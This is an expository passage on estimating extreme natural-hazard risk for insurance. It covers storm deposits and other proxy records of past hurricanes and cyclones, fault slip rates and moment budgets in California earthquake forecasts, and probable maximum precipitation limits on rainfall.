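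The two curves differ much less within the range of the evidence. They agree at about 100 years, and the 500-year flood on the log-Pearson III curve is roughly a 325-year flood on the mixture curve. For an insurer interested in the 250-year flood, the two curves differ only modestly once the older data at Pueblo are included.

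## Storm deposits and other natural records of past hurricanes

Measured storm records can be very short. Australia's cyclone observations, for example, begin in 1909 and are consistent only from 1981. But hurricanes, like floods, leave physical traces that can outlast any written account. Researchers use these traces, known as proxy records, to infer past storms, and their field is called paleotempestology. Reinsurers have long been interested in the field and paid for some of its early research, according to Nautilus' *The secret messages in ancient storms*.

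### Sand layers, beach ridges and tree rings

Many coastal ponds lie behind a low sand barrier. Fine, dark mud settles in them in calm weather. When a hurricane drives the sea over the barrier, the water carries sand into the pond, where new mud later buries it. Researchers drill a core from the pond bed, look for sandy layers, and estimate their ages by radiocarbon-dating plant remains. Radioactive lead and cesium help date the most recent mud.

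In *Historically unprecedented Northern Gulf of Mexico hurricane activity from 650 to 1250*, Rodysill, Donnelly and colleagues (2020) compared cores from two such sites in northwest Florida with known storms. Between 1851 and 2012, 74 storms passed within 150 km of Basin Bayou. According to a surge model, nine of them raised the water enough to cross the barrier, but the core has only three sand layers from that time. At Shotgun Pond, 15 of 99 storms could have flooded the pond, and the core has four layers. Hurricane Michael, a Category 5 storm in 2018, increased the sand at the top of the Shotgun Pond sediment by only about 5%, too little to count as a storm layer.

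Storm deposits can also be misdated. At Western Lake, near Basin Bayou, earlier researchers dated bulk mud instead of plant remains. In a neighboring lake, such mud gives ages 985 years too old, which may explain why the storm dates from Western Lake and Basin Bayou do not match.

Beach ridges also preserve evidence of past storms. On parts of the Queensland coast in Australia, rows of sand ridges run parallel to the shore, with the oldest furthest inland. A cyclone's storm surge, the rise in sea level caused by its wind and low pressure, can pile sand onto the ridge nearest the sea. The height of the ridge is then a minimum for the height of the water. Researchers date the sand by optically stimulated luminescence, which measures how long the grains have been in the dark, with an error of 10 to 400 years.

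Tree rings date storms to the exact year. Longleaf pines in southern Mississippi grow latewood, the outer part of each ring, from July to September, and heavy rain from a hurricane makes it wider.

### From surge height to storm intensity

To find what kind of storm left a deposit, researchers simulate storms of various strengths over the local seabed and coastline and see which ones raise the water high enough to leave it. The size of the sand grains is another clue. *Tropical cyclone wind speed constraints from resultant storm surge deposition* (Brandon, Woodruff and colleagues, 2013) uses it to estimate wind speeds near St. Marks, Florida.

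Very different storms can produce the same surge, because surge depends on a storm's size and track as well as its intensity. Lin, Lane and colleagues (2014), in *Heightened hurricane surge risk in northwest Florida revealed from climatological-hydrodynamic modeling*, examined the simulated storms that produced more than 5 m of surge at Bald Point, on Apalachee Bay. Category 4 hurricanes caused 39% of these surges, Category 3 hurricanes 28% and Category 5 hurricanes 15%. The remaining 18% came from Category 1 and 2 hurricanes, which tend to be wider. Sand layers are therefore better evidence about flooding than about wind, which causes much of an insurer's loss.

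### A 5-meter surge in northwest Florida

Lin and colleagues estimated in three ways how often a 5-meter surge reaches Bald Point. First, they modeled the surges of the 297 storms recorded in the region from 1851 to 2012 and fitted a curve to the results, which gave a return period of about 400 years. Next, they simulated 10,000 storms in the climate of 1981–2000, equivalent to 5,175 years of storm activity, and got a return period of about 40 years. Finally, they used a 4,000-year core from nearby Mullet Pond. Some of its layers contain much more coarse sand than any recent storm has left, probably because the sea covered the whole barrier. Covering it today would take about 5 meters of water. These layers occur once every 42 years on average.

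In the simulated storms, the 100-year surge is 6.3 m and the 500-year surge is 8.3 m, so the 250-year surge would be roughly 7.4 m. Eyewitness accounts from the bay describe surges of no more than 3 to 4 m.

Flaws in the historical record probably explain part of the tenfold difference. The first 40 years of the record include only one Category 4 storm in the region, compared with 9, 6 and 11 storms of Category 4 or 5 in the next three 40-year periods. Before aircraft and satellites, observers missed the peak strength of many storms. Since 1960, Category 4 and 5 storms have passed through the region every 3.7 years, close to the simulated interval of 3.1 years.

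The agreement between 40 and 42 years is less conclusive than it looks. The 5-meter figure assumes that the barrier has always had its present shape. The surge model can also be far off for individual storms. It gave less than 1 m for Hurricane Dennis in 2005, when a nearby gauge measured about 2.1 m. The sediment figure is also an average over very different periods. Lane (2011), in *Late Holocene Hurricane Activity and Climate Variability*, found that hurricanes reached the bay most often 2,700 to 2,400 years ago and least often 1,900 to 1,600 years ago and in the past 600 years. Such an average could match a simulation of 1981–2000 by coincidence.

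Sediment sites can also help correct a model as well as check it. In *Integrating climatological-hydrodynamic modeling*, Begmohammadi, Blackshaw and colleagues (2024) reconstructed surges since 1850 at a site in the Bahamas and used them to adjust simulated surge risk.

### Queensland beach ridges in an insurance model

In *A long-term view of tropical cyclone risk in Australia*, Mortlock, Nott and colleagues (2023) published the first losses from a catastrophe model adjusted to a proxy record of cyclones. They used 114 cyclone deposits from about the past 6,000 years at five sites in North Queensland. A typical site has one deposit for about every 300 years. Several cyclones may have built each ridge, but the team used only the topmost layer, so the data are censored and leave out most storms.

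The ridge heights had to be corrected before they could indicate a cyclone's strength. Local sea level has fallen by about 1.5 m in 5,000 years, so an ancient surge could reach a given height more easily. The team assumed a steady fall, which lowers the corrected height of a 3,000-year-old ridge by 0.9 m. At sites open to the ocean, it also subtracted an allowance for waves. During Cyclone Debbie in 2017, waves added about 2% to water levels at sheltered places and more than 50% at exposed ones.

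The third correction was for the tide, which typically varies by about 2 m at these sites and whose level during each cyclone is unknown. The team converted ridge heights into central air pressure, which is lower in stronger cyclones, and found that the tide could raise or lower the estimated pressure by 17 to 26 hectopascals (hPa). For each event, they sampled 10,000 points in the tidal cycle and kept the median pressure.

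The team then pooled the 114 pressures and fitted a generalized extreme value curve. The ridges at the five sites extend along about 100 km of a 600 km shoreline, so they multiplied the single-site rate by six, which turned one event in 300 years at a site into one in 50 years for the whole coast. This assumes that no cyclone left a ridge at two sites. The sites are at least 50 km apart, and Cyclone Debbie's surge was less than half its maximum 20 km from the peak.

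The resulting curve gives a return period of about 20 years for a Category 5 landfall somewhere on this coast (Australian scale, about 929 hPa or lower). The modern record gives about 90 years, so such landfalls were almost five times as frequent in the past. Both figures are extrapolations. The modern record has 26 landfalls in about 50 years, only eight of them extreme enough to use in the fit. The ridge data begin at a return period of 50 years, and the team extended the curve to shorter ones.

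The loss model, CyclAUS, contains a 50,000-year synthetic event set with about 370,000 cyclones, based on some 300 real ones since 1969. It reproduces the recent frequency of landfalls almost exactly, at 0.88 a year compared with 0.89 in the observations. To match the ridges, the team made the simulated cyclones intensify up to twice as fast. They left the property and its vulnerability unchanged and calculated the losses again:

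| Return period | Increase in loss from the costliest cyclone of the year |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 281% |
| 50 years | 274% |
| 100 years | 251% |
| 200 years | 229% |
| 500 years | 202% |
| 1,000 years | 196% |

The average annual loss rose by 251%. Interpolating between the rows, the 250-year loss increases by about 220%, to about 3.2 times the present estimate. A model can therefore closely match 50 years of landfalls and still give a 250-year loss less than a third of what older evidence implies.

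The increases are largest at short return periods, for which the ridges provide no evidence. The increases depend on the decision to speed up intensification, which strengthens ordinary cyclones as well as extreme ones. The ridges do not show whether past cyclones were stronger, more numerous or both.

Mortlock and colleagues think natural storm records are most useful for putting today's risk in context and for planning for the worst case, which they estimate as a landfall near Cairns at 870 hPa. They do not propose their results as a present-day view of risk. If low solar activity or volcanic eruptions caused the more active periods, they may be a poor guide to current conditions.

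### Misread deposits

The Queensland results also assume that cyclones built the ridges. *Anatomy of sand beach ridges* supports this by tracing distinct layers in the ridge nearest the sea to four known cyclones of the past century. But Tamura, Nicholas and colleagues (2018), in *Coarse-sand beach ridges at Cowley Beach, north-eastern Australia*, examined one of the five sites with ground-penetrating radar and found that ordinary waves build the core of each ridge, up to about 2.5 m above mean sea level. Cyclone surges deposit most of the sand above that, and wind may add some. The crests there are 3.5 to 5.1 m high, so surges still account for most of the upper part of each ridge, which matters most for the Queensland results.

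Tamura and colleagues also conclude that cyclones are more likely to flood the ridges at high tide. If so, the ridges mostly record cyclones that arrived near high tide, and sampling the whole tidal cycle evenly overestimates the strength of those cyclones. At Cowley Beach, assuming high tide instead of middle tide changes the estimated pressure by 26 hPa. Mortlock and colleagues point to a reason the ridges could instead underestimate a cyclone's strength, which is that the water often rises well above the ridge the cyclone leaves behind. Neither study shows which error is larger.

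A gap in the sequence of ridges may reflect a quiet period, or the sea may have washed some ridges away, as Nott (2015) points out.

Researchers can measure some of these errors by simulating the proxy. Wallace, Dee and colleagues (2024) did this for the Mississippi pines in *A Proxy System Modeling Approach to Combining Tree-Ring and Sediment-Based Paleotempestological Records*. They simulated 57,800 storms near the forest and drew from them 1,000 possible storm histories for the years 850 to 2005. They then converted each year's storm rainfall into latewood width, using a formula fitted to real trees. This let them compare the storms indicated by the simulated trees with the storms in each history.

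The usual rule counts a year as a storm year if its latewood is in the widest quarter. This rule missed 27% of the years with storms, so the true number of storm years was about 37% higher than the count. Lowering the cutoff to the widest 30% reduced the share missed to 12% and produced almost no false alarms. Real trees would probably produce more false alarms, because they also respond to other summer rain, while the simulated trees responded only to storm rain.

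The rings could not distinguish years with one storm from years with several, and they were more likely to record slow storms that passed nearby. They were also a weak indicator of intensity. Storms in the years with ring widths in the widest quarter had average winds of 70 knots near the forest, compared with 67 knots for all storms, and only about 10% of them were major hurricanes (Category 3 or higher) at landfall. The simulated tree-ring counts had a correlation of 0.52 with sediment records of all hurricanes but only 0.30 with records of major ones. Tree-ring and pond records may therefore disagree only because they recorded different storms.

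### Short records and changing climates

Even if all the deposits are read correctly, their record may differ from the modern one by chance. If Category 5 cyclones reach North Queensland every 20 years on average, the probability of at most one in 50 years is 29%, so the modern record there is too short to rule out that rate. A change in climate isn't needed to explain the difference, but climate may have contributed, because since 1981 the Pacific has mostly been in a phase that suppresses cyclones on this coast.

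Chance is a weaker explanation at Mullet Pond. If its coarsest layers formed at random, once every 42 years on average, the probability of none in the 160 years after 1851 would be about 2%. But Rodysill and colleagues cite detailed modeling that puts the surge of an 1852 hurricane above 5 m. If that hurricane counts as one such event, the relevant probability is that of no more than one, which is 11%.

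Rodysill and colleagues found that hurricanes struck northwest Florida more often between 650 and 1250 than in the centuries since. Shotgun Pond had up to nine storm layers in a 168-year window, compared with four since 1851, and Basin Bayou had up to seven in 161 years, compared with three. Such a contrast at one pond could be due to chance. If layers formed at a constant average rate of five per 168 years, the probability that at least one of nine separate 168-year windows would contain eight or more is about 70%.

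Agreement between sites is better evidence of a change in climate. Four sites show the active period, but three are within about 20 km of each other and probably recorded many of the same storms. Basin Bayou, 200 km away, is more independent, because only two modeled storms since 1851 flooded both it and Shotgun Pond. The Basin Bayou core has a gap from 650 to 900, so it can confirm only the later part of the active period. Rodysill and colleagues link that period to warmer water in the tropical Atlantic and the Gulf of Mexico. In Massachusetts, hurricanes became more frequent between 1400 and 1675, while the Gulf coast was quiet. An insurer with property on both coasts would have seen a smaller change in its total risk than either record suggests.

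Modern records do not always make the risk look too low. Schultz (2014), summarizing the Florida surge study, noted that the direction of the bias on other coasts is not obvious. In Belize, storms have been more frequent in the recent past than in earlier periods. For *An annually resolved 5700-year storm archive reveals drivers of Caribbean cyclone frequency* (2025), Schmitt, Gischler and colleagues drilled a 30-meter core from the Great Blue Hole, a flooded sinkhole offshore. Its sediment forms yearly layers about 2.4 mm thick, which they could count like tree rings. They also found that earlier cores from the hole had lost their top sections, which could explain a dating error of some 340 years in one previous study.

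The new core contains 574 storm layers from the past 5,700 years, or about ten per century. It has 16 layers for the 19 storms known to have passed nearby since 1950, so it preserves about 84% of them. Nine of the 16 date from 2000 to 2022. By 1,000 years ago, the site's rate had risen to 14 storms a century. Even at that rate, the probability of nine or more between 2000 and 2022 would be about 0.5%.

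Schmitt and colleagues attribute the recent increase to global warming and project 45 storms for this century if it continues. The projection is very uncertain, because nine storms in about 22 years give a 95% confidence interval of about 18 to 76 per century, but the whole interval lies above the long-term average. An insurer that replaced the rate since 1950 with the 5,700-year average would cut its estimate of storm frequency in Belize by more than half.

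## Fault slip rates and the limit they set on earthquake rates

The Earth's plates move at nearly constant speeds. In California, the Pacific plate slides past North America by about 50 mm a year. The rock beside a locked fault bends until the fault slips suddenly in an earthquake. Some faults also creep, slipping slowly without shaking. Over the long run, earthquakes and creep together must match the motion of the plates, so a fault's slip rate is evidence about future earthquakes even where nobody has recorded one. No physical law similarly fixes how many hurricanes must strike a coast in a thousand years.

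### The moment budget of a single fault

Seismologists measure an earthquake's size by its seismic moment:

M₀ = μ × A × D

Here μ is the stiffness of the rock, A is the area of the fault that ruptures and D is the average slip. Magnitude M puts the moment on a logarithmic scale:

M = (2/3) × (log₁₀ M₀ − 9.05)

with M₀ in newton-meters (N·m). A magnitude 8 earthquake has about 32 times the moment of a magnitude 7.

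Replacing D with the yearly slip rate gives the moment that a fault accumulates each year. For a fault 100 km long and 15 km deep that slips 10 mm a year in rock with a stiffness of 30 GPa, this is

(3 × 10^10 Pa) × (1.5 × 10^9 m²) × (0.01 m) = 4.5 × 10^17 N·m.

If the fault does not creep, its slip rate is enough for a magnitude 7.0 earthquake every 80 years, a 7.5 every 440 years or an 8.0 every 2,500 years.

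The slip rate limits the average rate of magnitude 7.5 earthquakes on this fault to 0.23% a year, far below the 5.8% upper bound from a 50-year record with no such earthquakes. But the slip rate limits only the total moment, not how the fault divides it between moderate and great earthquakes.

### The split between sizes and the maximum magnitude

Across a large region, earthquakes usually follow the Gutenberg-Richter relation:

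log₁₀ N = a − bM

where N is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude M or more, a reflects how active the region is, and b is close to 1. Earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more are then ten times as common as those of magnitude 7 or more. The large ones still release most of the moment, because moment grows faster with magnitude than numbers fall.

The tail index, used earlier for cyber losses, is b/1.5 for seismic moment, or about 0.67 when b is 1, so the mean moment would be infinite if the relation had no upper limit. But the slip rate gives the actual mean, which a seismologist can use to work out a maximum magnitude. If b is 1 and the relation stops abruptly at a maximum magnitude m, the total moment per year is 2 × 10^(a − m) times the moment of a magnitude m earthquake.

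The table applies this formula to the example fault. Every row uses the same budget:

| How the fault releases its moment | Average interval, magnitude 6.5 or more | Magnitude 7.0 or more | Magnitude 7.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only magnitude 7.0 | 80 years | 80 years | never |
| Only magnitude 7.5 | 440 years | 440 years | 440 years |
| Only magnitude 8.0 | 2,500 years | 2,500 years | 2,500 years |
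| Gutenberg-Richter up to 7.5 | 99 years | 410 years | never |
| Gutenberg-Richter up to 8.0 | 160 years | 550 years | 2,300 years |

Raising the maximum magnitude from 7.5 to 8.0 makes earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more rarer, because the largest ones account for so much of the fault's moment budget. A modeler who assumes a larger maximum therefore has to lower the rate of moderate earthquakes or explain where the extra moment comes from.

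The area of a fault gives a separate estimate of its maximum magnitude. *Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast, Version 3 (UCERF3)* (Field, Biasi and colleagues, 2013) uses three formulas that relate magnitude to ruptured area. The simplest is M = 4.2 + log₁₀ A, with A in square kilometers. For the example fault's 1,500 km², the three formulas give 7.3 to 7.4. A magnitude 8.0 earthquake confined to this fault would need an average slip of 25 m, but typical slip at that magnitude is between 4 and 5 m, so the rupture would have to spread to other faults.

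The maximum magnitude assumed in a model can turn out to be too low. The previous California model, UCERF2, set a limit of 7.0 for earthquakes away from mapped faults in most of the state. In 2010, a magnitude 7.2 earthquake struck just across the Mexican border, although it may have occurred on a mapped fault. UCERF3 uses limits of 7.3, 7.6 and 7.9 in different versions.

### Measuring slip rates and digging trenches

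Geologists estimate a slip rate by dating a feature the fault has cut, such as a stream channel. A 10,000-year-old channel with a 100 m offset implies 10 mm a year. GPS stations measure how the ground is deforming now, but UCERF3 had only about 20 years of GPS data, which may not represent the long-term rate.

Many faults have neither kind of direct measurement. For UCERF3, Field and colleagues had slip-rate data on about 150 of some 350 fault sections. Where data were missing, they often estimated the slip rate from when the fault last moved. They assigned a range of 0.2 to 1.0 mm a year to faults that had moved within the past 130,000 years but not the past 11,000. The two ends of that range imply earthquake rates that differ by a factor of five.

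The 2023 national model combines five sets of slip rates, and one extreme value can distort their average. Field, Milner and colleagues give the example of the King Range fault in northwestern California in a draft of *The USGS 2023 Conterminous U.S. Time-Independent Earthquake Rupture Forecast*. One set's rate for that fault was 570 times the median, which pulled the weighted average up to 60 times the median. In response, the team cut that set's weight from 10% to 2%. The new weights reduced the share of fault sections where the average was more than double the median from 12% to 5%.

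Trenches dug across a fault provide evidence about how its slip is divided among earthquakes of different sizes. Geologists look for soil layers that past ruptures broke and date the layers above and below each break. On the southern Hayward fault, near San Francisco, they found an average of 168 years between ruptures, with a 68% range of 147 to 191 years. Estimates for some other sites are far less certain. At Julian, on the Elsinore fault, the average is about 3,250 years, with a range of 1,800 to 18,700.

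Multiplying the interval by the slip rate gives the average slip per earthquake. If a trench across the example fault showed a rupture every 290 years, each would average about 2.9 m of slip, which points to earthquakes of about magnitude 7.4 that break the whole fault. An interval of 80 years would point to magnitude 7.0. But small ruptures may leave no trace. In UCERF3, a trench halfway along a rupture has a 64% chance of revealing it at magnitude 6.5 and a 97% chance at magnitude 7.5.

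Trench evidence also depends on interpretation. On the Carrizo Plain section of the San Andreas fault, the estimated interval between earthquakes fell from 225 years in UCERF2 to 115 years in UCERF3. A later reassessment for the 2023 model allowed for the possibility that geologists had counted too many earthquakes and lengthened California's intervals by 16% on average.

### Solving for the rates of all ruptures at once

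The California Earthquake Authority, the state's main residential earthquake insurer, helped pay for UCERF3. State law requires the Authority's insurance rates to reflect the best available science.

The model divides California's faults into about 2,600 short subsections. A possible rupture is any chain of two or more neighboring subsections that passes a set of plausibility tests, such as jumping no more than 5 km between faults. One version of the fault map yields 253,706 ruptures. The unknowns are their yearly rates, f_r, which have to satisfy several kinds of equation as closely as possible:

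- **Slip rates.** For each subsection s, Σ D_sr f_r = v_s, where D_sr is the slip that rupture r causes there and v_s is the subsection's slip rate.
- **Trenches.** At each trench site, Σ P_r f_r, summed over the ruptures that pass through it, equals the rate of earthquakes found there. P_r is the chance that rupture r leaves a visible trace.
- **Regional seismicity.** The rates of all ruptures of a given magnitude add up to a target based on the Gutenberg-Richter relation and the number of earthquakes observed since 1850.

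Another set of equations keeps the mix of magnitudes on each fault close to that of earlier models. A computer then searches for a solution by changing the rates at random and mostly keeping changes that improve the fit.

The evidence cannot determine so many rates uniquely. A single search leaves about 96% of the ruptures at a tiny minimum rate, and the ruptures with higher rates differ from one search to another. Field and colleagues averaged ten searches for each of 1,440 versions of the model, which experts had weighted by plausibility. They found that the remaining ambiguity hardly affects the shaking expected at a given place, but they caution that this may not hold for statewide losses, which can depend more on large, rare ruptures.

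Solving the equations together exposes conflicts in the evidence. On the Carrizo Plain, the model gives a detectable rupture every 193 years, compared with 115 years from the trench. Adding earthquakes there would push the statewide rate near magnitude 7 above the observed rate. The model could compensate by removing earthquakes elsewhere, but those are needed to match slip rates. The model's rates for the southern San Andreas average 25% below the trench estimates. Each rate is within the 95% range for its site, but the sites probably recorded many of the same earthquakes, so their estimates may share one error.

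The combined evidence also limits how a fault's slip can be divided between moderate and large earthquakes. If every fault followed its own Gutenberg-Richter relation, the moderate earthquakes needed to account for the slip would outnumber those observed. Removing the excess would require cutting slip rates by 25% to 63%. Field and colleagues gave no weight to the hypothesis that every fault follows such a relation. They instead started by assuming that, on most faults, earthquakes near the fault's maximum size release two-thirds of the moment.

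### Ruptures that spread across several faults

UCERF2 mostly kept faults separate, and its rate of earthquakes between magnitudes 6.5 and 7 was higher than the observed rate. Joining faults can correct this because larger earthquakes use up the budget in fewer events. Suppose two faults like the one in the example lie end to end. If they always rupture separately, each produces a magnitude 7.4 earthquake every 290 years, so the pair produces one every 145 years. If they always rupture together, the doubled area gives a magnitude of 7.7 and the average slip rises from 2.9 to 4.1 m, so one earthquake every 410 years uses the same budget.

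California's totals changed in the same direction:

| Magnitude | Average interval in UCERF2 | Average interval in UCERF3 |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 or more | 4.9 years | 6.3 years |
| 7.5 or more | 53 years | 52 years |
| 8.0 or more | 680 years | 500 years |
| 8.2 or more | 10,000 years | 2,400 years |

The rate of earthquakes of magnitude 6.7 or more fell by 23%, while the rate for magnitude 8 or more rose by 37%. Newly added faults also contributed to the changes.

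In both UCERF2 and UCERF3, an earthquake larger than about magnitude 7.9 occurs somewhere in California once in 250 years on average. Estimated losses could still differ considerably between the models, because a moderate earthquake under a city can cost more than a great one in the desert. In UCERF2, the Cucamonga fault in the Los Angeles region had a fairly high rate of earthquakes near magnitude 6.7. In UCERF3 it ruptures less often, but sometimes as part of an earthquake as large as magnitude 8.

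Seismologists disagree about how often faults rupture together. Schwartz argued in 2018 that UCERF3 linked faults too readily, and Page replied in 2021 that it did not link them readily enough. Field and colleagues had compared UCERF3 with the lengths of 258 ruptures around the world and found that, if anything, it had too few long ones. A worldwide comparison cannot show what a particular fault will do, and they accept that the Cucamonga fault might never rupture with its neighbors. Some versions of the 2023 model confine ruptures strictly to separate segments, and others allow jumps of up to 15 km. The model includes about 580,000 possible ruptures in the western United States.

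### A comparison with simulated earthquakes

A physics-based simulator can also divide the slip budget among earthquakes. RSQSim starts with a map of faults and their slip rates, then calculates how stress builds up and how each rupture transfers stress to other faults. Vazquez and Jordan (2025), in *Assimilation of deterministic multicycle earthquake simulations into probabilistic rupture forecasts*, compared UCERF3 with almost a million years of simulated earthquakes in California. For each fault subsection, they tested whether the number of simulated ruptures was consistent with the range of rates in UCERF3.

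At the 5% significance level, 25% of subsections failed the test, compared with about 5% expected if the two models agreed. At the 1% level, 15% failed. Testing individual ruptures revealed little, because more than 95% of UCERF3's ruptures of magnitude 6.7 or more occur less than once every million years on average.

The simulator produced 60% more earthquakes than UCERF3 at magnitude 6.7 or greater, but fewer above 7.9. Its largest was magnitude 8.1, whereas UCERF3 has one of magnitude 8.2 or greater every 2,400 years. Part of the difference arises because the simulated faults have a total moment about 50% higher, mainly because they extend to a depth of 18 km, about 5 km deeper than the average in UCERF3. Vazquez and Jordan attribute other discrepancies to slip rates and to the way simulated ruptures interact.

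The comparison uses no real earthquakes, so it cannot show which model is closer to the truth. An earlier study found that maps of expected shaking from the same simulation closely resembled those from UCERF3. That agreement is less surprising because the two models share a fault map and much of their slip-rate data. Their results still differ for the largest earthquakes, which the slip rates do not determine.

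### Creep and missing moment

Creep uses up part of the budget without causing earthquakes, and its effect depends on where it happens. Suppose it accounts for 40% of the example fault's budget. If the upper part of the fault creeps freely and the rest stays locked, earthquakes rupture a smaller area, and the fault produces a magnitude 7.2 every 220 years. If the whole fault creeps at 40% of its slip rate between earthquakes, it still produces magnitude 7.4 earthquakes, but only every 480 years. UCERF3 treats creep as a loss of area until it reaches 90% of the slip rate, and the 2023 model lowers that threshold to 40%. Creep is hard to detect on slow faults, so both models apply a 10% loss of area where there are no creep data.

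The share of California's moment budget that earthquakes release is uncertain. Ground deformation implies a total of about 2.8 × 10^19 N·m a year, roughly a third of it away from mapped faults. If earthquakes released all of this and followed the Gutenberg-Richter relation, California's maximum magnitude would be about 8.4, and an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more would strike about every 210 years on average. The earthquakes in UCERF3 release only about 2.15 × 10^19 N·m a year, and those of magnitude 8 or more strike every 500 years on average. Most of the difference is away from mapped faults, and Field and colleagues could not explain it. They cite estimates from various regions that earthquakes release between 20% and 100% of such off-fault deformation.

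The historical record is too short to show whether California earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more occur every 210 years or every 500 years on average. None occurred from 1850 to 2011, and the probability of that is 46% if the average interval is 210 years and 72% if it is 500 years.

The same uncertainty mattered off Tohoku, in northeastern Japan, before the magnitude 9 earthquake of 2011. The Pacific plate moves beneath Japan there by about 80 mm a year. A zone 500 km long and 200 km wide would accumulate 2.4 × 10^20 N·m of seismic moment a year, enough for a magnitude 9.0 earthquake every 150 years, or every 300 years if half the motion were creep. Releasing all of that moment in magnitude 7.5 earthquakes would require one every ten months. The known earthquakes of the previous century had released only a fraction of the moment accumulated at that rate, and official forecasts for this coast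 went up to about magnitude 8. A moment budget could therefore have shown that either creep accounted for most of the motion or much larger earthquakes were possible, but determining which was true would have required evidence of how firmly the plates were locked.

### Using the rupture rates in loss models

The 2023 model describes shaking at individual places. Petersen, Shumway and colleagues (2023), in *The 2023 US 50-State National Seismic Hazard Model*, consider its estimates best defined for return periods between about 475 and 10,000 years. The lower limit reflects the model's simplified treatment of aftershocks, and the upper limit reflects how hard it is to interpret prehistoric earthquakes. An insurer's 250-year loss can still come from shaking within this range. If a portfolio covers ten cities that never shake in the same earthquake, its 250-year loss could come from shaking with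 a 2,500-year return period in each city.

An insurer needs individual ruptures to calculate portfolio losses, and the 2023 model has more than 400,000 in California alone. *Reducing the NSHM23 California Rupture Set for Earthquake Risk Applications* (Crume, Velasquez and colleagues, 2026) describes how the catastrophe modeler Moody's is reducing that number. The method sets the rates of many ruptures to zero and raises the rates of the rest, so that the remaining set still reproduces the original shaking hazard, mix of magnitudes and geographic pattern. It gives more weight to places with more exposure. The abstract does not give the size of the reduced set or compare its losses with those from the full set.

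Matching the hazard at every site would not be enough to preserve the tail of portfolio losses. Suppose one rupture damages two cities once in 1,000 years, causing a $50 billion loss in each. Replacing it with two separate ruptures, one for each city and each at the same rate, leaves the hazard in both cities unchanged. But an insurer covering both cities would face a $50 billion loss every 500 years instead of a $100 billion loss every 1,000 years. Preserving the mix of magnitudes makes such errors less likely, but only a comparison of portfolio losses could rule them out.

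Moody's is also developing a version in which probabilities depend on the time since the last rupture. A moment budget gives only a long-run average, which for the southern Hayward fault is one earthquake every 168 years, or about 0.6% a year. Its last large earthquake was in 1868. If stress builds up steadily between ruptures, the chance in the coming year is probably higher than the average. How much higher depends on how regular the intervals are. Multi-fault ruptures complicate this calculation because one stretch of fault can rupture in many different earthquakes. Crume and colleagues are testing whether intervals become less regular as ruptures involve more faults.

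## Physical upper limits on rainfall and wind

A fault's area limits the magnitude of the earthquakes it can produce on its own. Meteorologists have looked for similar limits on rainfall and wind, since air can hold only so much moisture and a warm sea can supply a storm with only so much energy. A modeler who knew such a limit could cut off the tail there, even if a curve fitted to the records continued far beyond it.

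For more than 75 years, US engineers have relied on a rainfall limit called the probable maximum precipitation (PMP). They design the most hazardous dams and all nuclear power plants to withstand the flood it would cause. The traditional definition of PMP is the greatest depth of rain physically possible for a given duration, storm area, place and time of year.

### From a great storm to a probable maximum

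The rain that a storm drops on one place is roughly

P = E × w × q × D

Here q is the moisture in the rising air, w is the speed at which the air rises, E is the share of the moisture that falls as rain, and D is the duration. The National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024) explains how the standard method uses this relation. Nobody could measure w when the method was developed, so its designers assumed that a few recorded storms had already come close to the greatest possible combination of E and w. Such a storm could then have produced more rain only if the air had been moister. The method has four main steps:

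1. **Choose great storms.** Analysts start from a catalog of extreme rainfalls. Many of the measurements come from surveys of containers that happened to be outdoors. A mason jar supplied the figure of 780 mm in 4.5 hours at Smethport, Pennsylvania, in 1942.
2. **Scale each storm to the greatest possible moisture.** Precipitable water is the depth of water that would result if all the vapor in a column of air condensed. Analysts multiply the observed rainfall by the ratio of the maximum precipitable water for that place and season to the amount present in the storm. They usually cap this ratio at 1.5.
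3. **Move the storms to the site.** Analysts decide where else each storm could have occurred, then adjust its rainfall for the moisture and terrain at the new location.
4. **Draw an envelope.** They plot the adjusted depths against duration and storm area, and draw smooth curves over the highest points.

Suppose a storm dropped 300 mm of rain from air with 50 mm of precipitable water, and the maximum for that place is 65 mm. The scaled rainfall is

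300 mm × 65/50 = 390 mm.

If the maximum at the dam site is 60 mm, moving the storm there reduces the figure to 390 × 60/65 = 360 mm. If another storm gives 420 mm for the same duration and area, the envelope must be at least 420 mm there, and the first storm no longer affects the result. A PMP estimate can therefore depend on a single storm.

### The case against a limit on rainfall

The US National Academies concluded that neither physics nor statistics yet provides a compelling case for an upper limit on rainfall. The hydrologist Robert Horton worked on a physical theory of this limit from the 1910s until his death in 1945 but never completed one. Such a theory would need the maximum speed of an updraft, which meteorologists still cannot specify.

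Past estimates of the limit have also proved too low. In 1994 an earlier review by the Academies showed a curve above the world's record rainfalls at the time, which gives about 3,730 mm for 96 hours. In February 2007 a tropical cyclone dropped 4,936 mm in 96 hours on La Réunion, in the Indian Ocean. In 2017 three-day rainfall from Hurricane Harvey exceeded earlier PMP estimates for Texas, and a later study found that a slower track would have brought much more rain. The highest three-day total at a long-term station during Harvey was 1,043 mm, and another study estimated its return period at about 9,000 years.

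The National Academies found no clustering of the largest rainfall observations just below a maximum value, as there should be if storms often approached a limit. Extreme value fits to individual gauges often give a shape parameter of zero or more, which implies no limit. This evidence is weaker than the failure of the physical arguments for a limit, because a few decades of data cannot show how the tail behaves at return periods of a million years. Rainfall must have some limit, if only because the planet has a finite amount of water, but nobody has shown that the limit is low enough to be useful.

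Even a real limit would be a poor quantity to estimate, because it is very sensitive to the shape parameter. In the earlier rainfall example, a shape parameter of −0.1 puts the limit at 400 mm and the million-year level at 325 mm. A short record could not distinguish that value from −0.01, which raises the limit almost eightfold, to 3,100 mm, but the million-year level by only half, to 487 mm.

### Weaknesses in the four steps

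Investigators were more likely to survey a storm for the storm catalog if it killed people or damaged railroads, and they did fewer surveys once the federal dam-building program slowed. The catalog is therefore not a statistical sample. Nobody knows how many comparable storms are missing, so analysts cannot calculate the sampling uncertainty.

The moisture step assumes that 30% more moisture brings 30% more rain. Extra moisture can also strengthen the updrafts, and recent research suggests that one-hour extremes increase by 1.5 to 2 times as much as moisture does, so 30% more moisture would bring 45–60% more rain. Analysts may also base the "maximum" moisture on the dew point with a 100-year return period, which can be exceeded. The National Academies found no clear justification for capping the ratio of maximum to observed moisture at 1.5.

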